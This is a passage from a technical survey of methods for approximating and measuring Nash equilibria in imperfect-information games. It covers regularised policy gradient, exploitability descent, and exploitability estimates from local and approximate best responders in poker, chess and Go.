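| CFR, table-based | 0.011 | 0.030 |
| Best CFR variant, table-based | 0.0004 | 0.0006 |

The neural policy gradient methods are therefore the best only among neural methods that learn from sampled games. In a game small enough for tabular methods, the best CFR variant gets several hundred times closer to equilibrium than they do.

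The entropy weight had a large effect on the results. On average, policy gradient methods did best with a weight between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. A researcher who ran PPO with default settings would have concluded that it works badly in these games.

The comparison has several weaknesses, most of which Rudolph and colleagues point out. Four of the five games are similar board games. Only one algorithm represents each older family, and for fictitious play and the double oracle method it is the original version, although dozens of later variants exist. Most settings varied only between an eighth and eight times their default, so the search would have missed good settings further away. Preliminary experiments suggested that all the algorithms would keep improving after 10 million steps. The policy gradient methods also started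 from a favourable default, because their entropy weight of 0.05 came from the earlier work on MMD, which had used two of the same games.

### Moving the magnet

A fixed magnet leaves some utility loss however long training continues. One solution is to let MMD converge, make the resulting strategy the new magnet and start again. For example, in a biased version of matching pennies, player one wins 9/4 pennies if both players show tails and 1/4 if both show heads, and loses 3/4 if the coins differ. In equilibrium, both players show heads 75% of the time. The table shows where MMD settles with α = 0.2 and squared distances, starting from a uniform magnet.

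| Round | Magnet: chance of heads | Result: chance of heads | NashConv of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% and 50% | 69.2% and 78.8% | 0.096 |
| 2 | 69.2% and 78.8% | 75.5% and 76.3% | 0.028 |
| 3 | 75.5% and 76.3% | 75.3% and 74.9% | 0.009 |

Each round reduces the distance from equilibrium to about a fifth, although α stays the same.

Yu and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games, this procedure always moves closer to equilibrium and converges to one. With the usual entropy-based distance, the proof requires an equilibrium that gives every complete plan for the game a positive probability. Kuhn poker has no such equilibrium, because no equilibrium includes a plan to check a King and then fold it to a bet.

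The practical algorithm, NashPG, applies the same idea to neural networks. It runs PPO with a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy and resets the reference after a fixed number of updates, usually 10,000. This takes about 20 more lines of code than ordinary PPO. NashPG has no convergence guarantee because it stops each round early and penalises differences separately at each information set.

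Measured by exact exploitability, NashPG did about as well as the other methods in Kuhn poker. It was competitive or better in Leduc poker, abrupt Dark Hex and abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, and its final exploitability was typically lower than MMD's. Noise disrupted learning in NashPG, MMD and R-NaD when regularisation was too weak. With too much regularisation, MMD settled further from equilibrium, while NashPG and R-NaD only improved more slowly.

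The researchers used a regularization strength α of 0.2 for all three methods in the main comparison. MMD can also reduce its bias by lowering α during training, so the results could be closer if it did. In three larger games, the researchers had to evaluate the strategies using matches and trained opponents. NashPG beat MMD in no-limit hold'em, but its leads in Battleship and a large version of Liar's Dice were within the variation between runs.

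Yu and colleagues also investigated why R-NaD had done badly in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison, even though it too resets its reference strategy. They replaced its network update rule with PPO. This sometimes made R-NaD worse in Kuhn and Leduc poker, but in larger games it removed much of the gap to NashPG. R-NaD's weakness in large games therefore seems to come from its update rule rather than its form of regularisation.

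*EMAgnet* (2026) moves the magnet gradually instead of resetting it. The magnet is a network whose weights are a running average of the actor's past weights. As the actor cycles through strategies, this average blends them, so the magnet favours actions that have proved useful. A uniform magnet pulls equally towards every action, including those that are never worth playing. The paper therefore tests the method on standard games and on modified versions with many such actions.

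### Noise in the critic

The critic can also limit how close a program gets to equilibrium. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, examine generalised advantage estimation, the standard way PPO estimates advantages. This method adds up the differences between successive value estimates during a game, so its result varies with the later actions the players happen to choose. This noise fades in many single-agent problems as the strategy becomes nearly deterministic, but it remains in games with hidden information because their equilibrium strategies are usually random.

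In matching pennies, for example, both of player one's actions have an advantage of zero when player two plays heads and tails equally often. An advantage estimate that uses the full outcome is still +1 or −1 every time, even when the critic's values are exact. Fan and Farina use a critic that estimates the value of each action, and they average over the actions that could have followed. With an exact critic, their estimate here is always zero.

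They added this estimate to PPO and tested the modified algorithm on Liar's Dice, abrupt Dark Hex and abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. Its exact exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of every baseline, including MMD and PPG, with about 5% more computation. Their tuned baselines also had lower exploitability than Rudolph and colleagues had reported, so the earlier figures were not the best these methods can achieve. The new critic receives both players' hidden information during training, but the finished strategy does not need it.

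### Learning in a simulated game

Holeček and Lisý address a different problem, the number of real games a program needs. Their program, NashDreamer, learns a model of the game from real play. The model receives both players' actions because, with only one player's, it could not separate the rules of the game from the opponent's habits. Either R-NaD or MMD can update the strategy.

In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, NashDreamer with R-NaD reached ordinary R-NaD's final exploitability after about a quarter as many interactions with the real game. It also needed fewer interactions in Goofspiel with five cards. With the default settings, it did worse than ordinary R-NaD in Leduc poker because the model made errors in dealing the cards. MMD gained little in the small games, where it had largely converged before the simulated training began.

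For two larger games, Holeček and Lisý report lower bounds on NashConv, using the same amount of opponent training for every method. The table shows averages over ten runs at the end of training.

| Update method | Goofspiel, 13 cards: ordinary | With NashDreamer | Battleship, 5×5: ordinary | With NashDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-NaD | 0.356 | 0.168 | 1.155 | 1.169 |
| MMD | 0.732 | 0.763 | 1.022 | 0.817 |

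The model helped R-NaD in Goofspiel and MMD in Battleship, but made little difference in the other two cases. The runs also varied widely. For ordinary R-NaD in Goofspiel, two standard deviations were 0.291.

In Goofspiel, ordinary R-NaD had about half the measured NashConv of MMD, although MMD usually did better in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison. Holeček and Lisý used the same general-purpose MMD settings in every game, including a fixed magnet, and the bias from the fixed magnet may account for part of MMD's NashConv.

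## Training strategies to minimise the loss directly

CFR and actor-critic learning lower the utility loss indirectly, by reducing regret or by raising each player's own payoff. Another approach is to treat NashConv as an error function and change the strategies in whatever direction reduces it. If NashConv reaches zero, the strategies form an equilibrium. The trained strategies can then be deployed as they are, without computing an average.

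Minimising the loss directly is difficult because each player's loss contains a maximum over all possible responses, so every training step requires computing a best response. The slope of the loss also jumps wherever the best response switches. Outside two-player zero-sum games, training can stop at a local minimum that is not an equilibrium.

### Kinks and false minima

Matching pennies shows the jump. As before, x and y are the players' leans towards heads, and the payoffs are xy and −xy. If x is positive, player two's best response is always to show tails, and if x is negative, always to show heads. Either way it earns |x|. Player one's best response to y earns |y|, so

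NashConv = |x| + |y|.

Plotted against x, the loss is a V with its point at the equilibrium, x = 0. The slope is 1 or −1 however close x is to zero, so steps of a fixed size never settle. From x = 0.05, for example, steps of 0.1 alternate between −0.05 and 0.05. The steps must shrink for x to converge. Kinks like this are common at mixed equilibria because the opponent is usually indifferent between several responses there, so a small change in strategy can switch which response is best.

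One remedy is to smooth the loss. Goktas and Greenwald, in *Exploitability Minimization in Games and Beyond*, subtract from the response's gain a penalty of α/2 times the squared distance between the response and the current strategy. In matching pennies, this changes the V-shaped loss near the equilibrium to (x² + y²)/(2α), whose slope shrinks to zero at the equilibrium. The smoothed loss is still zero only at an equilibrium, provided each player's payoff is concave in its own strategy, as it is when players mix over a finite set of actions.

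Smoothing does not remove local minima. Suppose two players each choose A or B. Player one earns nothing from B. From A, it earns 2 if player two also chooses A and 1 otherwise. Player two earns 3 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. A is always better for player one, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose A. The table starts from a profile in which player one chooses A a quarter of the time and player two always chooses B.

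| Profile | Player one's loss | Player two's loss | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting profile | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Player one chooses A 35% of the time | 0.65 | 0.40 | 1.05 |
| Player one chooses A 15% of the time | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Player two chooses A 10% of the time | 0.825 | 0 | 0.825 |

Any small change to this profile raises NashConv, even if both players change at once. Gradient descent with small steps ends here whenever both players start by choosing A less than half the time. Learners that followed their own payoffs would do better, since player one would move to A and player two would follow. Descent on the sum keeps player one from moving towards A because that would add more to player two's loss than it would take off player one's.

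For general games, Goktas and Greenwald guarantee only a stationary point, where no small change reduces the smoothed loss to first order. They tested two algorithms on two-player, non-zero-sum games in which the players shared a constraint on their actions. Not every random starting point led to an equilibrium, and the algorithms needed 10 and 11 restarts on average. If the loss is exact, a failed run is easy to recognise because its loss stays above zero.

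In a two-player zero-sum game, NashConv is convex when the strategies are in sequence form, so every local minimum is an equilibrium. *ApproxED* proves that it is also convex in games with more players if the total payoff is constant and each player's payoff is the sum of their payoffs from separate two-player games. But when a neural network represents the strategies, NashConv need not be convex in the network's weights.

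### Exploitability Descent

Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues (2019), in *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent*, apply the idea to two-player zero-sum games. Each iteration of their algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute a best response to each player's current strategy.
2. At each of the player's information sets, calculate the value of every action against that best response.
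3. Shift probability towards the better actions.

Fictitious play and Exploitability Descent both begin by computing a best response, but fictitious play then mixes it into an average strategy, while Exploitability Descent uses it only as a training opponent.

The two learners in Exploitability Descent never play each other. As shown earlier, NashConv in these games is the sum of the two strategies' exploitabilities, each of which depends on only one player's strategy. In matching pennies, self-play circles because y determines the direction in which x moves, whereas Exploitability Descent moves x towards zero whatever y is.

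The algorithm holds the best response fixed to find the direction of the step. Lockhart and colleagues prove that this is valid even at a kink, where best responses tie and the gradient does not exist. Any of the tied best responses gives a subgradient, which can be used in place of the gradient.

Convergence follows from a bound on player one's regret. Let bᵗ be the best response to player one's strategy πᵗ in round t. By definition, πᵗ earns v − e(πᵗ) against bᵗ, where v is the value of the game and e is exploitability. An equilibrium strategy would have earned at least v against every bᵗ, so player one's total regret R over T rounds is at least the sum of the exploitabilities. The average exploitability of the strategies used in training is therefore at most R/T, and at least one of them is no more exploitable than that average.

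With step sizes of 1/√t, the update keeps R within the bound of the second actor-critic theorem, so the upper bound on the best strategy's exploitability shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The guarantee applies to a strategy that the algorithm trained, though not necessarily the last one. Keeping track of the best strategy takes almost no extra computation, because every iteration already computes a best response.

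The theorem requires counterfactual values. The ordinary action values q are the counterfactual values divided by B(I), the probability that chance and the opponent lead to information set I. A best responder often avoids parts of the game, which makes B(I) zero and q undefined. With q, the bound has an extra term that does not shrink with more iterations, and Lockhart and colleagues saw progress stall in some early experiments. Their reported results use counterfactual values, but with a softmax, a function that turns unrestricted numbers into probabilities, and they have no finite-time bound for that version.

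Lockhart and colleagues tested exploitability descent on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice with one six-sided die each, and a four-card Goofspiel in which players learn only who won each bid. With strategies stored in tables, NashConv fell about as fast per iteration as it did with CFR and fictitious play. Neural networks converged more erratically, but in two of the games they came closer to equilibrium than any of the table-based algorithms after the same number of iterations. Lockhart and colleagues suggest that the networks generalised across similar situations. The networks also benefited from a search over sizes and learning rates, since the plots show the best result for each game.

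In Leduc poker, the network reached an exploitability of 0.08 after 100,000 iterations, a level that NFSP reached after about a million. This comparison overstates the advantage of Exploitability Descent, because each of its iterations evaluates the network at every information set and computes an exact best response, whereas NFSP learns from sampled games. These steps take little computation in Leduc poker, but in abrupt Dark Hex one exact evaluation takes 47 seconds even with specialised software, so 100,000 would take 54 days.

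### Learning the best response

Exact best responses are also out of reach in most games with continuous actions, such as choosing a price or a location. In *ApproxED*, Carlos Martin and Tuomas Sandholm therefore train the responses alongside the strategies. They start from the function

φ(x, y) = Σᵢ [uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x)],

where x is the current profile and y lists one candidate response for each player. The largest value of φ over all y is NashConv. Training can then adjust y to raise φ and x to lower it.

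Training both the strategies and the responses to them by plain gradient steps makes them cycle again. In a game with payoffs xy and −xy, the best response flips when x changes sign. A single stored response has to move gradually to the other side before it is useful again, and x overshoots in the meantime.

Martin and Sandholm offer two solutions. In the first, a neural network b takes the whole profile as input and outputs a response for each player. It can learn a rule such as "tails if x is positive, heads if x is negative", so its response switches as soon as x changes sign. If the strategies are themselves networks, b takes their weights as input. The second solution keeps ten candidate responses per player and trains the profile against whichever currently earns the most. All ten candidates learn, with weights that fall from 1 for the best to 0.1 for the worst, because the others could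 remain useless forever if only the best learned.

The experiments compared both methods with other gradient methods that work for continuous actions, over 64 trials per game. Both new methods did best in a game where an attacker picks a point in a square and a defender tries to place one or two points close to it. They also converged fastest in two- and three-player Kuhn poker. They converged in three-player matching pennies and in a two-player game by Lloyd Shapley, a classic case in which fictitious play cycles, while the other methods diverged. The comparison leaves out CFR, which does not readily extend to continuous actions, so the poker results do not show that these methods are a good way to solve poker.

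### When the responder is weak

The approximate loss φ(x, b(x)) cannot exceed the true NashConv, because b(x) is one of the responses over which NashConv takes the maximum. A low value may therefore mean either that the profile is close to equilibrium or that the responder is poor.

How much harm a poor responder does depends on the kind of error it makes. In matching pennies, suppose the responder for player two favours the correct side but only half as strongly as it should. It then earns |x|/2 instead of |x|, and the minimum is still at x = 0. If the responder instead always shows heads, it earns −x, so training minimises its target by pushing x up to 1, where player one always shows heads. That strategy is one of the most exploitable in the game, since a true best response would earn 1 against it, while this responder earns −1.

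The appendix of *ApproxED* gives a condition for convergence when NashConv is convex. Let εₜ be the responder's shortfall in round t and cₜ the step size. The condition requires the step sizes to have an infinite sum, so that the strategies can move any distance during training, and the sums of cₜ² and cₜεₜ to be finite. With steps of 1/t, a shortfall that falls in proportion to 1/√t meets the condition, but a constant shortfall does not, however small. Martin and Sandholm do not prove that their responders meet this condition, and leave a general convergence proof to future work.

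Their argument also treats the response as fixed during each step, whereas the method with the network b accounts for how b's output changes with the profile. This makes no difference to first order if b gives an exact best response. When b's response is imperfect, the extra term can steer the profile towards strategies to which b responds poorly.

### Projected Exploitability Descent

With three or more players, NashConv no longer splits into separate exploitabilities, and changing one player's strategy affects everyone's loss. In *Approximating N-Player Nash Equilibrium through Gradient Descent*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) nevertheless run gradient descent on the sum of the losses in games where all players choose once, at the same time. Their method outperformed fictitious play and regret matching on a standard collection of such games. They prove convergence only for convex payoffs,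 and only to a local minimum. The proof also assumes that the gradient changes gradually, but in matching pennies it jumps at the equilibrium.

Ganzfried's Projected Exploitability Descent (PED) extends the method to games with several moves and hidden information. It represents strategies in sequence form. Each iteration computes a best response for every player, holds these responses fixed to compute a subgradient, uses it to take a step, and projects the result onto the nearest valid strategies.

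Ganzfried's final score is the largest loss of any player, but PED minimises the sum of the players' losses. The largest loss has an extra kink wherever the player with the most to gain changes, and between these kinks its slope depends on only one player's loss. The sum avoids both problems, but it still has kinks where a player's best response changes. In three-player Kuhn poker with a five-card deck, minimising the sum reduced the largest loss to 0.0016, while minimising the largest loss directly reduced it only to 0.0236.

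The test games were three-player Kuhn poker with five and six cards, which have 20 and 24 information sets per player. These games are small but still too hard for known exact methods. A solver that took 1.1 seconds with four cards had not finished after eight hours with five. Ganzfried ran each algorithm for 20,000 iterations, starting from uniform strategies.

With five cards, CFR's average strategy improved very quickly for several hundred iterations and then became considerably worse. Fictitious play also improved quickly but oscillated. PED improved more slowly but almost never got worse, and it finished with about the same largest loss as fictitious play and a lower sum of losses. With six cards, CFR and fictitious play stayed ahead of PED throughout.

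Ganzfried got the best results by running fictitious play for 1,000 iterations and then starting PED from the profile with the smallest maximum loss. This brought both measures well below 0.0001. Descent can end in a false minimum, so a good starting point matters. Fictitious play seems to provide one here, but the evidence comes from two versions of a single game. Three-player Leduc poker is already too large for PED to store the sequence form explicitly.

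### Scoring with a fresh responder

Exploitability Descent and PED can use the same loss for training and for the final score because they compute it exactly. Reusing a learned responder for the final score is risky. Over thousands of steps, training adjusts the profile so that that responder earns little against it, so the responder's failures are likely to be concentrated around the finished profile.

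Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest measured loss adds to the bias. Suppose that a hundred checkpoints all have a true loss of 0.10, and that the responder finds anywhere from half to all of it, with every fraction equally likely. The lowest measured loss would be about 0.05, and it would come from the checkpoint where the responder found the smallest fraction of the true loss.

The remedy is to freeze the profile and train a new responder against it from scratch. Yu and colleagues do this in their larger games, training a newly initialised PPO opponent at every checkpoint. Using one responder to choose the checkpoint and another to estimate the reported loss also removes the selection bias. A fresh responder can still fail to find the best response, but the profile has not been trained against it and so has not adapted to its weaknesses.

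For some problems, results can also be checked without a responder. Martin and Sandholm applied their methods to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake data and another tries to tell it from real data. They measured the distance between 1,000 generated samples and 1,000 real ones, and both of their methods beat the alternatives on that measure.

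## Estimating the loss with a trained or searching opponent

When a game is too large to calculate an exact best response, researchers fix the strategies under test and use search or training to look for a strong response. With all the other strategies fixed, the responder faces a single-agent problem, so researchers can use any standard reinforcement learning method.

### Lower bounds and sampling error

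Let b be any strategy that the responder finds for player i. It cannot earn more than a best response, so

uᵢ(b, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π) ≤ ℓᵢ(π).

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' current payoffs sum to zero, so the payoffs of two responders, one for each seat, add up to a lower bound on NashConv. If a response gains 0.3, the loss is at least 0.3, but a response that gains nothing gives an uninformative bound, because the loss is never negative. An upper bound has to cover every possible response, which grid-based verifiers for auctions try to do.

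The inequality holds for expected payoffs. Researchers estimate these from a sample of games, and a lucky sample can put the estimate above the true loss. Sampling error is large in poker. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports 44,852 games of no-limit hold'em between a program and professional players. The program won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per game, with a 95% confidence interval of ±220. The AIVAT method narrowed the interval to ±40 by correcting each result for luck. It estimates how much each card, and each random choice by a player with a known strategy, changed the expected payoff, then subtracts those changes. The changes average zero, so subtracting them does not bias the result.

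The lower end of a 95% interval is a lower bound on the loss with 97.5% confidence, because the bound fails only when the estimate is too high. Picking the responder with the highest measured gain also biases the estimate upward. Suppose ten responders each truly gain 0.10, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.05. The highest of the ten measurements will then average about 0.18. Measuring the chosen responder's gain again, using only new games, removes this bias.

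### Local best response

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response (LBR), a search that takes little computation and requires no training. LBR plays hands of no-limit hold'em against the program under test. It cannot see the program's cards, but it can look up how the program would act with any cards.

LBR first computes the probability of each hand the opponent could have. It starts with equal probabilities for all possible hands. After each of the opponent's actions, it multiplies each hand's probability by the chance that the opponent would take that action with that hand, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the opponent always raises with two aces but only one time in ten with two fives, a raise multiplies the probability of aces relative to fives by ten. This calculation is exact and does not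 group similar hands.

LBR then looks one action ahead, on the assumption that both players will check or call for the rest of the hand. Let P be the pot, k the number of chips needed to call, and w the probability of having the better hand at the end. Folding is worth zero, and calling is worth

wP − (1 − w)k.

A raise of x chips can also make the opponent fold. If this happens with probability f, and w′ is the probability of winning against the hands that stay in, the raise is worth

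fP + (1 − f)[w′(P + x) − (1 − w′)(k + x)].

For example, suppose the pot is 10 chips, there is no bet to call, and LBR has a 40% chance of winning. Checking is worth 4 chips. If a bet of 10 would make the opponent fold 60% of the time, and LBR would beat only 20% of the remaining hands, the bet is worth 6 + 0.4 × (4 − 8) = 4.4 chips, so LBR bluffs. If the opponent folded only half the time, the bet would be worth 3 chips and LBR would check.

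LBR's choices form a legal strategy, so its expected winnings cannot exceed those of a best response. Because the players swap seats, the value of the game averages to zero, and LBR's average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability. Looking up the opponent's strategy takes the most time. With n bet sizes, a hand can take up to 1,326n + 1 times as long as in an ordinary match. The slowdown is much smaller for programs that compute their actions for all hands at once.

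LBR can bet too early because it looks only one action ahead. Against a player who calls every bet, when each player has 200 big blinds, a best response waits until all the cards are dealt and then bets everything if its chance of winning is above one half. It does this in half of all hands and wins three quarters of them, for an average of ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. LBR bets everything as soon as its chance passes one half, although later cards may lower that chance, and wins 34 big blinds per hand. When Lisý and Bowling made it check and call in the first two betting rounds, it won 49.

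### Results for poker programs

Moravčík and colleagues compare LBR's winnings against several programs, measured in thousandths of a big blind per game. The 95% confidence intervals range from ±37 to ±255, excluding the player that always folds.

| Program | Fold or call only | Pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, second round only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
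| Hyperborean (2014) | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 | 983 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 | 1,227 |
| Act1 (2016) | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 | 847 |
| Always fold | 250 | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| Full Cards | −424 | −536 | 2,403 | 1,008 |
| DeepStack | −428 | −383 | −775 | −602 |

Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, where the top three programs finished within 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand of each other in their matches. Against LBR, both lost more than 3,000 thousandths per hand. With 97.5% confidence, Act1, the least exploitable of the competition programs, loses at least 3,180 to its worst-case opponent, more than four times what it would lose by folding every hand.

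Each figure is a separate lower bound, so the highest one in a row is the most informative. Giving LBR more options does not always raise the bound. It won only 574 from Hyperborean when it could use all 56 bet sizes from the first round, but 4,675 when it had to wait until the last two rounds. A best response would never do worse with more options, but LBR can take an early profit, ending the hand before the opponent makes a larger mistake.

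The competition programs had solved abstract games that grouped hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes. Most of their measured losses came from the grouping. LBR won 4,789 from Hyperborean while using only bet sizes that Hyperborean had prepared for, and adding other sizes did not increase the winnings.

### Bets outside the simplified game

The program Full Cards has the opposite weakness. Lisý and Bowling's team computed its strategy without grouping hands, but allowed only folds, calls, pot-sized bets and all-in bets. In this simplified game, an exact best response could win 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and LBR lost 536. When LBR could use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403, more than 26 times as much as the exact best response could win in the simplified game.

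This is possible because the program's strategy has no entry for the new bets, so it has to translate each one into a bet it knows. Suppose it has learned to fold to a pot-sized bet half the time. A pure bluff of that size breaks even, because it wins the pot half the time and loses the same amount otherwise. If the opponent bets half the pot and the program treats this as a pot-sized bet, it still folds half the time. The bluff now wins the pot or loses half a pot with equal probability, for an average profit of a quarter of the pot. The program should have folded only a third of the time.

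Lisý and Bowling also tried a softer translation that chooses at random between similar known bets, but LBR still won 1,981. LBR also needed few unfamiliar bet sizes. It won 1,849 from the original version using only the minimum bet, bets of two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in bets.

The figure of 90 is a lower bound for the full game, because the best response used to compute it is also a legal strategy there. It is an upper bound only for opponents who stick to the simplified bets. More recent results have the same restriction. Yu and colleagues evaluate no-limit hold'em in a version with 16 actions per decision, so their trained opponents miss mistakes that can be exploited only with other bet sizes.

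### DeepStack's negative results

When DeepStack has to act, it solves the part of the game immediately ahead and uses neural networks to estimate the values of later situations. It does not store a strategy for the whole game or translate bets. LBR lost to it under every setting in the table. The last column shows a test aimed at the second betting round, where DeepStack relies most on its networks.

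Exploitability cannot be negative, so Moravčík and colleagues report a lower bound of zero. They conclude that DeepStack either is much less exploitable than the older programs or has flaws that only a more sophisticated search would find. The second possibility matters because LBR lost about as much to Full Cards in two settings as it did to DeepStack, then won 2,403 in a third. LBR did not beat DeepStack in that third setting, which is some evidence that DeepStack lacks this weakness, but none of these figures is an upper bound on what a best response could win.

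Moravčík and colleagues prove an upper bound for an idealised DeepStack. If its value estimates are wrong by less than ε and it runs T iterations of CFR for each decision, its exploitability is less than k₁ε + k₂/√T, where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. The actual program considers only a few bet sizes when it looks ahead, to make its decisions fast enough, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

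### Approximate best response

LBR's assumption about the rest of the hand is specific to poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced it with a neural network that learns the value of future situations. Their method, approximate best response (ABR), is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. At each of the responder's decisions, it works as follows:

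1. Use the opponent's known strategy to compute the exact probability of every hidden state, such as each hand the opponent could hold, and sample one of them.
2. Simulate play from that state. The opponent follows its fixed strategy, and the responder tries actions that have done well or that it has rarely tried.
3. If the simulation reaches a situation that is not yet in the search tree, use the network's estimate of its value. Otherwise, continue to the end of the game.
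4. Add the result to the averages for the responder's information sets along the way.

After 800 simulations, the responder chooses an action according to how often it tried each one. ABR keeps one set of averages for each information set, so the responder does not act on hidden information. The network then trains on the responder's games, learning to predict the search's choices and the final result.

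ABR works only if it can first list all possible hidden states and their probabilities. This is easy for the 1,326 hands in hold'em but impossible in games with vast numbers of hidden states.

Timbers and colleagues checked ABR on two small games with known answers by testing it against a player that chooses actions uniformly at random and against the A2C learner described earlier.

| Game | Strategy under test | ABR's value estimates | True NashConv | Share found |
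|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | Uniform | Table | 4.74 | 99.6% |
| Leduc poker | Uniform | Network | 4.74 | 85.9% |
| Leduc poker | A2C | Network | 4.78 | 93.3% |
| Liar's Dice | Uniform | Table | 1.56 | 97.4% |
| Liar's Dice | Uniform | Network | 1.56 | 94.2% |
| Liar's Dice | A2C | Network | 1.58 | 96.8% |

The missing share can distort comparisons between strategies. In Leduc poker, the true NashConv of the A2C learner is 0.04 higher than that of the uniform player. The network version of ABR estimated these values at 4.46 and 4.07, respectively. It ranked the two correctly, but the estimated gap of 0.39 is almost ten times the true one, because ABR found a larger share of the A2C learner's loss than of the uniform player's.

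In hold'em, Timbers and colleagues compared ABR with LBR on three simple strategies whose exploitability can be calculated. Both methods found essentially the whole loss of a player that always folds. Against uniform play, ABR found 98.9% of the loss and LBR only 64.6%. Against a player that always calls, ABR found 69% and LBR 99.1%. LBR did better there because it assumes the opponent will check and call for the rest of the hand, which is exactly what this player does. Taking the better result for each strategy would have found at least 98.9% of the loss, so it helps to use responders with different weaknesses.

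The paper's text describes no-limit hold'em with pot-sized and all-in bets, but the table's caption names limit hold'em. The numbers fit limit hold'em better. The table lists the always-call player's NashConv as 2.33 big blinds, but in no-limit hold'em with stacks of 200 big blinds, its loss would be about 50 big blinds in each seat.

ABR is a poor choice when an exact calculation is possible. When Timbers and colleagues compared the two in Leduc poker, the exact calculation took 30 microseconds and ABR took 150 seconds, five million times as long.

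### Chess and Go

Timbers and colleagues also ran ABR against their own versions of AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go through self-play. These games have no hidden information, so the responder only has to find moves that beat the program. The experiments ran for more than a day, using 64 specialised processors to play games and four to train the network. Simulating AlphaZero's full search inside ABR's search would have been too slow, so ABR predicted AlphaZero's replies from its policy network alone.

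In chess, ABR learned to beat a version of AlphaZero that had trained for 50,000 steps, but not versions that had trained for 100,000 or more. Those later versions almost certainly had weaknesses too, since even with its full search the program could beat Stockfish, a standard chess program, at level five but no higher. Timbers and colleagues think that the untrained responder never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. They suggest starting it from a network that has already seen the program play against itself.

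The Go program was much stronger. Using only its policy network, it won every game against two established Go programs. ABR still learned to beat it reliably no matter how much search the program used, but took longer to find the exploit when the program searched more.

The exploit depended on how the game was scored. ABR waited until the board was almost full and both players had passed, and the computer's rules then gave it the win. AlphaZero had estimated its own chance of winning at close to 100%. Human players would have removed the stones that could not survive before scoring, and AlphaZero would have won. The lower bound is correct for the game as programmed, but it is little guide to play under human conventions. Researchers therefore need to inspect a responder's games as well as its score. Later attacks on Go programs found other kinds of weakness.

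Timbers and colleagues also propose measuring how much training a responder needs. In chess, a strong program that loses to one clever line of play can have the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, but a responder would need very different amounts of training to beat each of them.

### Reporting results from trained opponents

Most recent work trains an opponent with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and even a simple algorithm can expose a weak strategy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained PPO opponents against fixed strategies in a two-player game, and they beat every strategy tested more than half of the time. Against independently trained PPO players, the opponents won 96% of games from one side and 91% from the other, which is enough to conclude that those players were far from equilibrium.

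When the trained opponent gains little, its training budget matters. Yu and colleagues train each new PPO opponent for 10,000 updates, whereas the strategies it faces in the larger games were trained for up to 250,000. Every learning method gets the same evaluation budget, but this does not make the bounds equally tight, since some strategies may take longer to exploit. A plot of the opponent's payoff during training would help, because a payoff still rising at the end of training shows that the bound is loose. Yu and colleagues also play the strategies against NashPG and find that the match results broadly agree with the exploitability estimates.

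Results can also vary with the random seed. Each trained opponent gives a valid lower bound on the loss, so the best one gives the tightest bound. If the true gains of three opponents are 0.30, 0.11 and 0.10, the loss is at least 0.30, although the average gain is 0.17. An opponent that earns less than the strategy it is meant to improve on is not a best response, since keeping the original strategy would earn more.

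Several responders that use the same algorithm may all miss the same weakness in a strategy. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which trains strategies for games with thousands of players, uses three responders against copies of the strategy under test. One learns with PPO and another with REINFORCE, a simpler policy gradient method. The third chooses the action with the highest learned value estimate. The paper evaluates each responder over 1,000 games and reports the best result, which it calls "estimated exploitability" to make clear that it is a lower bound. *OpenHoldem* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) similarly recommends using both LBR and a trained opponent for no-limit hold'em. It also recommends AIVAT and duplicate hands, where the players swap seats and replay the same cards.

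With more than two players, each seat needs its own responder. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tests Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, in a small three-player version of the game. A separate responder trains for each seat while Solly plays the other two. These responders won about 0.25 units per round against the later versions of Solly. Because a seat may itself be good or bad, its utility loss is the responder's reward there minus what Solly earns in the same seat against copies of itself.

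The best way to check a responder is to test it on a game where the exact loss is known. Rudolph and colleagues released software that computes the loss exactly in games with up to 27 million information sets, so researchers can now test neural-network responders on much larger games than Leduc poker. If Yu and colleagues also trained opponents in their four games with exact results, the comparison would show how much of the true loss such opponents miss. *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) reports exact exploitability in small games but only the results of matches in large ones, so the loss in the large games is unknown.

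The share of the loss that a responder finds also depends on the strategy being tested. ABR found 98.9% of the loss of one simple hold'em strategy and 69% of another's in the same game. Both strategies were very weak, whereas researchers mostly need estimates for strategies close to equilibrium. A responder that always falls 0.05 short of the best response would miss about 1% of the uniform player's loss in Leduc poker, but would miss all of the loss of a strategy that loses only 0.05. A useful calibration therefore includes strategies with small known losses, such as the average strategies from a long run of CFR.

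## Verifying equilibrium in auctions and other continuous games

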